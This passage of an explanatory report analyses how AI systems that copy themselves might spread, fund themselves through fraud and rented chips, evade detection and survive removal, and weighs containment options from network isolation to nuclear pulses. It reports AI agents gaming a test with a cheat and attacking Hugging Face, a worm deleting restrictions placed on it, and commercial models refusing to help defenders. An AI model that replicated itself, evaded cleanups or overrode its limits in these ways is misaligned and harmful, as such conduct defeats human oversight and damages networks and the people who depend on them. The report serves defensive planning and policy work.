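None of these cases tested all three properties against active defenders. The agents that copied themselves met no resistance, while those that did relied on OpenAI to launch more of them. A more informative test would release something like the Toronto worm into a segmented network of mostly secure machines, with staff trying to find and remove it.

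## Does combining the properties also create weaknesses?

A worm that reasons about each machine needs far more hardware and time than one that sends every machine the same packet. If a combined system's properties interfere with one another in this way, it could be easier to contain than a list of its abilities would suggest.

### Hardware

Slammer's code was 376 bytes long. The Toronto worm's model ran on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, more than 200 million times as much. Few office computers have that much GPU memory, so copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their reasoning requests to machines with GPUs. Each GPU in the experiment could handle only about three to six requests at once.

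This gives defenders a small number of machines to guard. Suppose each captured GPU supports copies that take over 20 more machines before defenders clean it, and one machine in 50 has a suitable GPU. Each captured GPU then leads to the capture of only 0.4 more on average, so the worm gradually loses its ability to reason even while it is still taking over machines. In the Toronto network, 5 of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs. At that density, each captured GPU would lead to about three more.

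Setting up a model is also harder than copying the rest of the worm. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model in 22 of 32 attempts, while ordinary copying succeeded in 30. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* attributes much of the difference to fragile software that better engineering could fix.

The shortage of suitable hardware is unlikely to last. The Toronto researchers estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data center GPUs in four years, most of them large enough for the worm's model. Smaller chips can also run better models than before. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the best models of any size. If a capable enough model could run on an ordinary office computer, all 20 captured machines in the example could support the worm's reasoning, instead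 of an average of 0.4.

The cost of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It fell 13-fold a year on average. The fall was fastest just after an AI model first reached a score, and two years later the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the overall fall at 5- to 10-fold a year.

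These figures probably overstate what a worm would gain. They are the prices customers pay, which can fall because AI companies are competing for business. A worm running on stolen chips would benefit only when the same reasoning takes less computing or the chips improve. Also, none of the five tests involved breaking into computers.

### Days instead of minutes

Slammer's spread was nearly complete within ten minutes, so a defender who needed two days to respond could only have cleaned up afterward.

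The same defender would have a good chance against the Toronto worm. The worm spread at a roughly steady rate at first, a little over three machines a day, and took about five days to reach half the network. Two days after the break-in, it would have about seven machines, leaving 26 to protect. It would take over about three more for each further day it went unnoticed.

A larger network might be harder to defend. The 15 runs shared a pool of GPUs that allowed each worm about ten requests at a time. That was more than an attacker with one GPU would have had, so it may have sped up the worm's spread at first. But the pool did not grow as the worm spread, whereas a worm that captured GPUs could do more reasoning with each one it added and might grow exponentially.

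Going from one machine to half of 33 takes about four doublings, or one every 30 hours. At that rate, a worm in a large network would triple in size during a two-day delay and take about 20 days to reach 75,000 machines. At Slammer's early growth rate, reaching that many would take under three minutes.

The time available to defenders will shrink as reasoning gets faster. The Toronto researchers attribute the worm's pace to the hundreds of requests it made to its model for each target. If reasoning took up all of the five days, the worm would reach half the network in about 26 hours with reasoning 4.7 times faster, and in about nine hours with reasoning 13 times faster. If a tenth of the five days was instead spent waiting for other machines to respond, a 13-fold speedup in reasoning would cut the total only to about 20 hours. The defender who needs two days would still arrive too late to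 save most of the network.

A combined system doesn't have to reason at every step. It could work out an attack slowly and then spread it as a small, fixed program, much as Conficker's author did by hand. The program could spread as fast as a classic worm, but it would share that worm's weaknesses, since one patch or signature would stop every copy until the system produced a new version.

### Traces

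Reasoning, communicating and using other people's computers all leave evidence. In the main Toronto runs, each copy sent its requests to the model through its parent, its parent's parent and so on back to the machine where the worm started, and the answers returned the same way. A defender who found one copy could have followed this traffic to others.

A strategic system could reduce many of the traces that the Toronto worm left, and a more capable one would also leave fewer failed attempts. It would have more trouble hiding its use of computing power, because reasoning on someone else's chip takes up capacity that the owner might notice is missing. Its copies would also have to exchange information to cooperate. The system could compute and communicate less, but then it would usually spread more slowly or its copies would cooperate less well.

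A system that spreads slowly is not necessarily easier to contain. If each copy makes half as many attempts to spread per day but survives twice as long, the reproduction number (R) stays the same. If it survives three times as long, R rises by half. Slower spread gives defenders more time, but they benefit only if they notice the system.

A system becomes more likely to be noticed as it grows. Suppose defenders have a 1 percent chance each day of noticing any given copy. If there were only one copy, they would take 100 days on average to notice it, but with 100 copies they have a 63 percent chance of noticing at least one on the first day. To grow tenfold while keeping the risk of detection about the same, the system would have to make each copy about ten times harder to notice. Crawley and Tanaka also note that larger populations may face more detection.

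The traces a system leaves help defenders only if someone is looking for them. The OpenAI agents' message board recorded their activity in detail, but Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test, and that they went on working together for days.

### Copies that are alike and copies that differ

Identical copies share the same flaws. Moore and colleagues found two programming mistakes in the part of Slammer that chose random addresses. Because of them, each copy kept cycling through the same limited set of addresses. The worm still covered the whole internet because each copy started from a different number, based on how long its machine had been running.

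Slammer's copies also slowed one another down by competing for the same network connections. Early on, each copy sent about 4,000 probes a second. At that rate, 75,000 copies would have sent 300 million a second, but the total leveled off at about 55 million after three minutes. Copies of an AI worm could compete for GPUs in the same way, though the Toronto worm did keep its copies from attacking the same target at once.

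The copies of the Toronto worm all used the same model and had the same weaknesses. An average of 68 percent of attempts succeeded on Linux machines where the main challenge was turning an ordinary account into an administrator's, but only 25 percent did on comparable Windows machines. More copies meant more attempts, but every copy still had trouble with Windows. A decoy that fools one copy will probably fool the others too, unless a copy that recognizes it warns the rest.

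A system could avoid shared flaws by letting its copies adapt separately, but their goals might then drift apart. Because software can copy itself almost perfectly, the drift would more likely come from what the copies learn or how they rewrite themselves than from copying errors. Selection could then widen the differences. Suppose most copies spend some of their effort on a common goal, while a variant ignores the goal and so multiplies 10 percent faster per generation. If the variant starts as one copy in 1,000, it will make up half the population after about 70 generations. The Toronto worm reached no more than seven generations, too few to show whether this would happen.

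Divergence would help defenders if the copies needed one another. In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, a population of AI agents grows only if it has more than about 463 members working together. A united population of 1,000 would grow, but if it split into three equal groups that refused to cooperate with one another, each would shrink. But if each group could sustain itself, defenders would face three adversaries, and a defense that stopped one might not stop the others.

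The OpenAI incident gives a little evidence that agents working side by side can disagree. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that judged the attack on Hugging Face malicious and decided not to take part. But about 700 others took part, so its refusal did little to protect Hugging Face.

A strategic system might vary its copies' methods while giving them all the same goal. The Toronto worm did this to some extent, because its copies ran the same model with the same aim but tried different attacks. Varying the attacks would make it harder for one patch to stop every copy, but the copies would still share any weakness in the model.

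### What resistance costs

Resistance often makes pathogens grow more slowly when the drug is absent, so doctors can sometimes bring an old drug back. Malawi stopped using chloroquine against malaria in 1993, after resistance became widespread. In a trial published in 2006, the drug cured 99 percent of the children who took it, because parasites it could kill had largely replaced the resistant ones.

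Resistance does not always continue to reduce fitness, because later mutations can compensate. In 1997, Stephanie Schrag and colleagues studied *E. coli* with mutations that made them resistant to streptomycin but reduced their fitness by 14 or 18 percent per generation. At a 14 percent disadvantage, resistant bacteria would fall from 99 percent of a population to 1 percent in a little over 60 generations. But some of the bacteria acquired further mutations that restored the lost fitness and left them resistant. When the researchers put the original, non-resistant gene back into these bacteria, the altered bacteria did 4 to 30 percent worse per generation than those that had stayed resistant, so withdrawing the drug would then favor the resistant ones.

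Software may lose very little by being resistant to a defense. A bacterium carries a resistance mutation all the time, whereas the Toronto worm stored its attack instructions in a library and looked up only those relevant to its current target. Unused instructions took up storage space but did not slow it down. Retraining a model can have a bigger drawback, because a model trained for one task sometimes gets worse at others, but a system could also keep the old version. Defenders therefore should not expect a combined system to lose its ability to beat a defense just because they have stopped using that defense for a while.

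### Which weaknesses are likely to last

The need for a large GPU depends on current technology, and defenders would be unwise to rely on it for more than a few years. The same is true of the worm's slow pace. Reasoning will always take longer than sending a fixed packet, but this helps defenders only if it also takes longer than their response. Defenders can get faster too, as Hugging Face did when it used AI to analyze the attack.

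Having many copies should remain a weakness for longer, because each additional copy gives defenders another chance to find one, however good the AI is. The trade-off between similar and different copies also looks hard to avoid, since similar copies share the same flaws and copies that adapt separately may stop cooperating.

Defenders can study a captured copy before deleting it. If the copies are alike, its passwords, messages and mistakes may show how to find and stop the others. These clues would be less useful against copies that had diverged, so defenders have a reason to act on them before the population has gone through many generations.

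## Could a combined system be removed after it had spread?

To eradicate rats from an island, people have to put every animal at risk, kill them faster than they breed and keep others from arriving. All three are harder with software. A stored copy of an AI model uses no power and sends no messages, so monitoring a network will not reveal it. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government that deleted every copy it held would have no way to prove this to a rival.

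A few missed copies could undo most of the work. Suppose a population of one million doubles every 30 hours when nobody interferes, which is roughly how fast the Toronto worm spread through its test network. If defenders remove all but 100 copies, the population is back to a million in about 17 days. If they remove all but one, it takes about 25 days. Finding the other 99, probably the most expensive part of the campaign, delays the recovery by about eight days. A population with a strong Allee effect would be easier to remove, because it would die out once defenders had pushed it below its critical size.

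*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into two steps. Containment cuts off what the system runs on, such as data centers, networks or electric power. Neutralization removes the system, and has to happen before anyone restores the power or the network. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its parameters among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the news shows that the emergency is ending, the program restarts the model, which now has a record of what went wrong the first time. The only sure remedies would be to keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the equipment.

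*The AI That Refuses to Die*, an article in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, reports that Anthropic researchers have tested part of this idea. They split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 connected Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes. The Toronto worm sent its model hundreds of requests for each target. At this speed, 300 answers of that length would take about four and a half days. A network of TV boxes would therefore be poorly suited to running an attack, but it could still store a copy of the model.

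In another of Anthropic's tests, a larger model installed a smaller one on all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, and on seven in the fifth. The researchers had made the devices easy to enter and did not show that the smaller model could spread by itself.

Defenders have the best chance early on. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a system has escaped its operators but still depends on a few computers that investigators can identify. Air and colleagues point out that there is no single off switch once copies are running on many people's hardware.

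### How a population could support itself

A system that stole all its computing power would keep losing machines as their owners noticed, so one that paid for it might last longer. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024), written for METR, considers AI agents that nobody controls and that earn money, spend it on computing power and run more copies of themselves.

One source of income they discuss is business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or manager and persuades a company to send a payment to the wrong account. They estimate that agents that captured 5 percent of this fraud would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If a data center GPU rents for $2 an hour, $100 million would rent about 5,700 of them for a year.

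The METR analysis does not treat the lack of a legal identity as a decisive obstacle, because agents could obtain chips through front companies or human accomplices. It also concludes that authorities would struggle to shut down most of a population that was spread over many small, hidden clusters of chips and used known methods of staying anonymous. It found no decisive barrier to a population growing very large, but its authors disagreed about how likely that was. One reason for doubt is that the agents would face competition from human criminals, who can use the same models for the same frauds, and from companies, which can use them for lawful work without hiding their computers.

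The reproduction number (R) also applies when copies rent some of their computers instead of breaking into them. Suppose a copy needs a GPU that costs $1,500 a month. If each copy earns $2,250 a month, two copies have enough left over to pay for a third. If each earns $1,400, they cannot cover their rent, and the population shrinks unless it finds free computing power. Defenders could therefore shrink the population without finding the copies, by making fraud less profitable or chips harder to rent.

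The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, states that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use before renting out computers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which models could start up rented machines and write self-spreading programs but struggled to prove an identity. Models have improved a great deal since those tests, and an agent that pays a person to open the account does not need to pass the check.

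In *AI 2027*, Ånestrand (2025) described a scenario in which agents of this kind appeared in mid-2026 and numbered about 100,000 by November 2026, with 70 percent working mainly to earn money. That date has passed, and nobody has reported such a population. A few well-hidden agents could have escaped notice, but 100,000 committing fraud and renting computers would be hard to miss.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports a comment from Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, that the agents in the OpenAI incident did what OpenAI had trained them to do, in a test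 environment with very lax security. Better security might have stopped those agents, but Misra's point matters less for removing a system that has already spread, because copies following a careless instruction are as hard to find as copies pursuing a goal of their own.

### Last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. The paper, written for the research organization RAND, covers an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and specialized AI sent to fight the rogue system. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to one data center, but thinks they are probably critical to any overall plan.

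A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and circuits below. Where the pulse is strongest, a conductor one centimeter long could pick up 500 volts, enough to ruin small components. But buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows reduces it about tenfold, and large data centers may be among the better-shielded buildings. Nobody can determine the real effect without setting off a weapon.

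One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people would need to keep fighting the AI. The AI might then restore itself from backups, as a hard drive that was switched off and not attached to a long cable would probably survive.

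**Internet shutdown.** The internet consists of separately run networks that exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew their announcements together, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of those networks are outside the United States, and the US government would need to control nearly all of them at once.

A second approach is to attack the domain name system, which translates names such as web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organizations run the system's 13 root servers, and nine of those organizations have their headquarters in the United States. After a day without those servers, most lookups would probably fail. People rely on names, but a program can store the numbers and use them directly, so the attack would hurt the defenders more than the AI.

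Cutting cables would be more thorough, but there are too many to cut them all. The world has more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, and more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still work. Slower connections would hinder a system that had to move a terabyte-sized model, but they would be much less of a problem for one that only had to send short instructions to its copies.

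Even a complete shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove the copies, without being able to go online to coordinate the search.

**AI against AI.** Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed, and a "hunter/killer" AI, which would enter infected machines and delete the rogue AI. Vermeer considers these more likely to work than the other options, but they do not exist yet. Under tight human control, such a program might lose to an opponent without those limits, but giving it enough freedom to win might let it get out of control too. Digital vermin that rewrote their own code to keep up would have at least two of the properties that make a combined system hard to remove. The hunter/killer AI would have a large advantage in computing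 power, because its operators could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI had to scavenge.

In August 2003, somebody made a crude attempt to remove one worm with another. The Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Windows. The second worm, Welchia, entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including one belonging to the US Navy and Marine Corps. Its task was also easier because Blaster did nothing to resist removal.

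The options can interfere with one another. A hunter that spreads over the internet has to finish before anyone shuts the internet down, and the rogue AI can keep spreading in the meantime. Vermeer suggests using the hunter first, then the shutdown, and the pulse only as an absolute last resort, but warns that even the combination might not be enough.

### What officials found they lacked

RAND also tested how people might make these decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, the players learned that AI agents beyond anyone's control had carried it out and were spreading worldwide.

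The players' responses depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if an AI had. They could not do both, and wrongly blaming China in the first week might have made it an enemy by the second, when they needed its help. They found some steps worth taking in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

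The players wanted to switch off the affected machines but doubted that the government could. It had no list of which systems to disconnect first and no established way to work with the companies, some of them foreign, that made and ran those systems. The players asked for people who could analyze an unfamiliar AI model quickly, communications that the AI could not have compromised, backups for essential services, and a private channel to Beijing. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario.

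That judgment deserves some caution. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts, mostly from RAND or similar organizations. They had two hours and no technical means of testing their ideas. The scenario also assumed that the agents had already spread, so the exercise could not show how likely this was. The exercise is better evidence that plans and equipment were missing, because participants who had held senior posts could say whether they knew of any.

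A real case of confusion followed in November 2026, when failures disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The Homeland Security Secretary repeated a contact's theory that a superintelligence might be responsible, though he said he was 98 percent certain the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that the causes included a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, and that nobody has found evidence of malicious activity. Shutting down networks in response to the theory would have done far more damage than the faults did.

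Gruetzemacher's plan is meant to match the response to both the threat and how certain officials are about it. Automatic cutoffs, like those that halt stock trading in a crash, would deal with accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow. They are easy to reset, so a false alarm does limited harm. Against an adversary, officials would begin by isolating particular machines and shut down networks or power only with higher approval and stronger proof. Each measure would stay in place until they confirmed that the threat was gone.

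Preparation could also lead officials to act sooner. If hospitals, food suppliers and water companies could manage for two weeks without the internet, officials would find it much easier to order a shutdown, and could do so while a system still depended on a few computers.

### Whom the law can reach

A program has no legal identity or assets, so the law has to act on the people and companies that it depends on or that released it.

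Developers and the organizations that deploy agents are the easiest to find. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an organization may believe it has shut down its agents while copies continue to run, and that the copies' actions are still attributable to the organization that first deployed them. Someone would still have to trace the copies back to that organization, which is much harder if they erase their records or came from an open-weight model that thousands of people had downloaded. The OpenAI agents were traceable because they ran on OpenAI's own computers. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that the attack on Hugging Face was an example of negligence. That description suits a court better than "rogue AI" does, because a negligence claim is always made against a person or organization.

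The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, or face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. These duties may prevent an escape or give early warning of one. They do little to help recover copies, because a developer cannot recall a model that other people have downloaded. They also apply mainly to models trained with very large amounts of computing, while the Toronto worm needed only a model that fits on one GPU.

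Rana and Singh propose rules for the agents as well as the models. Under their rules, an agent could not obtain cloud computing by itself or deploy copies without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Developers would also record how variants descended from one another, which would help investigators work out which copies existed and who had made them. But a signature protects only computers that check for it, and a copy on a stolen machine could disable the check. Müller and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research: humans should keep absolute and centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems. That is already impossible for open-weight models that people have downloaded.

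Cloud providers can stop a copy on their servers within minutes by closing the account, if they know which account it is using. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal would not have covered an agent working through an American front company. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, points out in the same Gulf News report that an agent might also run on computers whose owners were unknowingly paying for it.

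Chip sellers have more influence over future hardware than over chips already sold. Barnett notes that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power. Governments could therefore track most of it. But a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train may need only a few to run. If governments tracked 99 percent of 20 million GPUs, the other 200,000 could run 25,000 copies at eight GPUs each. Barnett considers the release of autonomous models almost impossible to reverse and argues for preventing dangerous models from being trained at all. Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favors strict limits on AI development.

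Payment firms can freeze accounts and refuse transfers, which would cut the income of a population that pays for its own computing. Cryptocurrency weakens this control. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes several ways for an agent and its copies to hold money. If they all draw on one wallet that the developer set up, the developer can cut off their funds by emptying it, but not if each copy has its own wallet. The copies still have to spend the money somewhere, so a chip rental company or an exchange that converts cryptocurrency into dollars may be the last place where authorities can intervene.

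Tornado Cash, a program that mixes cryptocurrency payments to make them hard to trace, shows the limits of legal action. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in 2022. Two years later, an appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the parts of the program that nobody could change or control, because they were not anyone's property. In August 2025, a jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two other charges. The program had been running for years by then, and his conviction did not shut it down.

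### Would failed attempts make it harder to remove?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" settings, where humans choose which AI systems get copied, from "ecosystem" settings, where systems copy themselves and those that spread best become common. They argue that in an ecosystem, any imperfect control selects for systems that can evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

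Repeated cleanups can quickly make copies that are better at hiding more common. Suppose one copy in 1,000 starts with a trait that helps it hide, and each cleanup removes half of the copies with that trait and 99 percent of the rest. Between cleanups, the population grows back to a million.

| Cleanup | Copies before | Copies left | Share of survivors with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000,000 | About 10,500 | 5% |
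| Second | 1,000,000 | About 33,000 | 71% |
| Third | 1,000,000 | About 360,000 | 99% |

The result depends on the time between cleanups. If defenders carried out all three before the population could grow, only about 126 copies would be left. Nearly all of those would have the trait, but seven more cleanups would reduce them to about one. Selection favors copies with the trait in both cases, but in the table they survive because they have time to multiply between cleanups. Defenders who can act only once a month might do better to wait until they have several methods ready and use them together, as doctors do with HIV drugs.

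In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that AI systems reproducing in the wild would probably be very hard to stamp out. He even expects some to escape eventually, by accident or because someone releases them, but he disagrees about how soon this will happen and how bad it would be.

Boudry argues that humans still breed AI. Müller and colleagues worry about the Darwin Gödel Machine, among other cases. It is a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Boudry replies that its designers chose the coding tests that determine which agents produce successors. Müller and colleagues also point to the many people who copy and modify open-weight models, each selecting for different things. Boudry compares this to thousands of farmers breeding crops and dogs without a central plan, and thinks it makes it less likely that all the models will develop in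 the same dangerous direction.

Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about whether selecting AI for intelligence is safe. They say that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which did not make the animals harder to control, whereas developers select AI for the abilities that might let it escape control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, while an agent with access to a computer can change its surroundings. The Toronto worm, for example, deleted some of the restrictions on it although nobody had told it to.

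In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even careful breeding can go wrong, because developers judge complex systems by their behavior in tests and may miss rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. They also cite the copying experiments by Pan and by Air as signs that the move to an ecosystem is now possible. They call the copying in Air's experiment unauthorized, but the researchers had instructed the agents to copy themselves, so the experiment is evidence that they can do so, not that they escaped their breeders. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities.

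Boudry's comparison with malware bears most directly on what would happen after an escape, but the reply does not address it. Boudry calls computer viruses the closest analogue to AI in the wild. For decades, virus writers have found new methods and defenders have caught up long before every computer was infected, without a truly catastrophic outcome. He expects the same of feral AI, with well-behaved AI helping to hunt it, and adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

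The history of malware supports part of this, since defenders usually found some measure that suppressed worms. It gives much less reason to expect removal, as Conficker's long survival shows. An endless arms race suppresses a system without removing it, which is tolerable only while the surviving copies do little harm.

The people who wrote malware also worked at human speed and risked arrest, and most wanted to make money, so they had reason to keep their victims' computers and banks working. A system that writes its own attacks may lack these limits. It could also hold back a method until defenders had committed to a defense, which no biological virus does and only some malware writers have done.

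Boudry's point about parasites is weakest for newly introduced species. Parasites and hosts that have long evolved together often reach a balance, but introduced species can destroy populations that have no defense against them. The brown tree snake wiped out most of Guam's native forest birds within a few decades of its arrival, and a fungus that people spread around the world has probably driven dozens of amphibian species to extinction. Boudry notes that humans did the same to many large animals, and replies that feral AI would face other AI rather than less intelligent prey. His forecast therefore depends on defenders having AI at least as capable as the escaped system, more computing power, and permission to use them quickly, but the commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to help.
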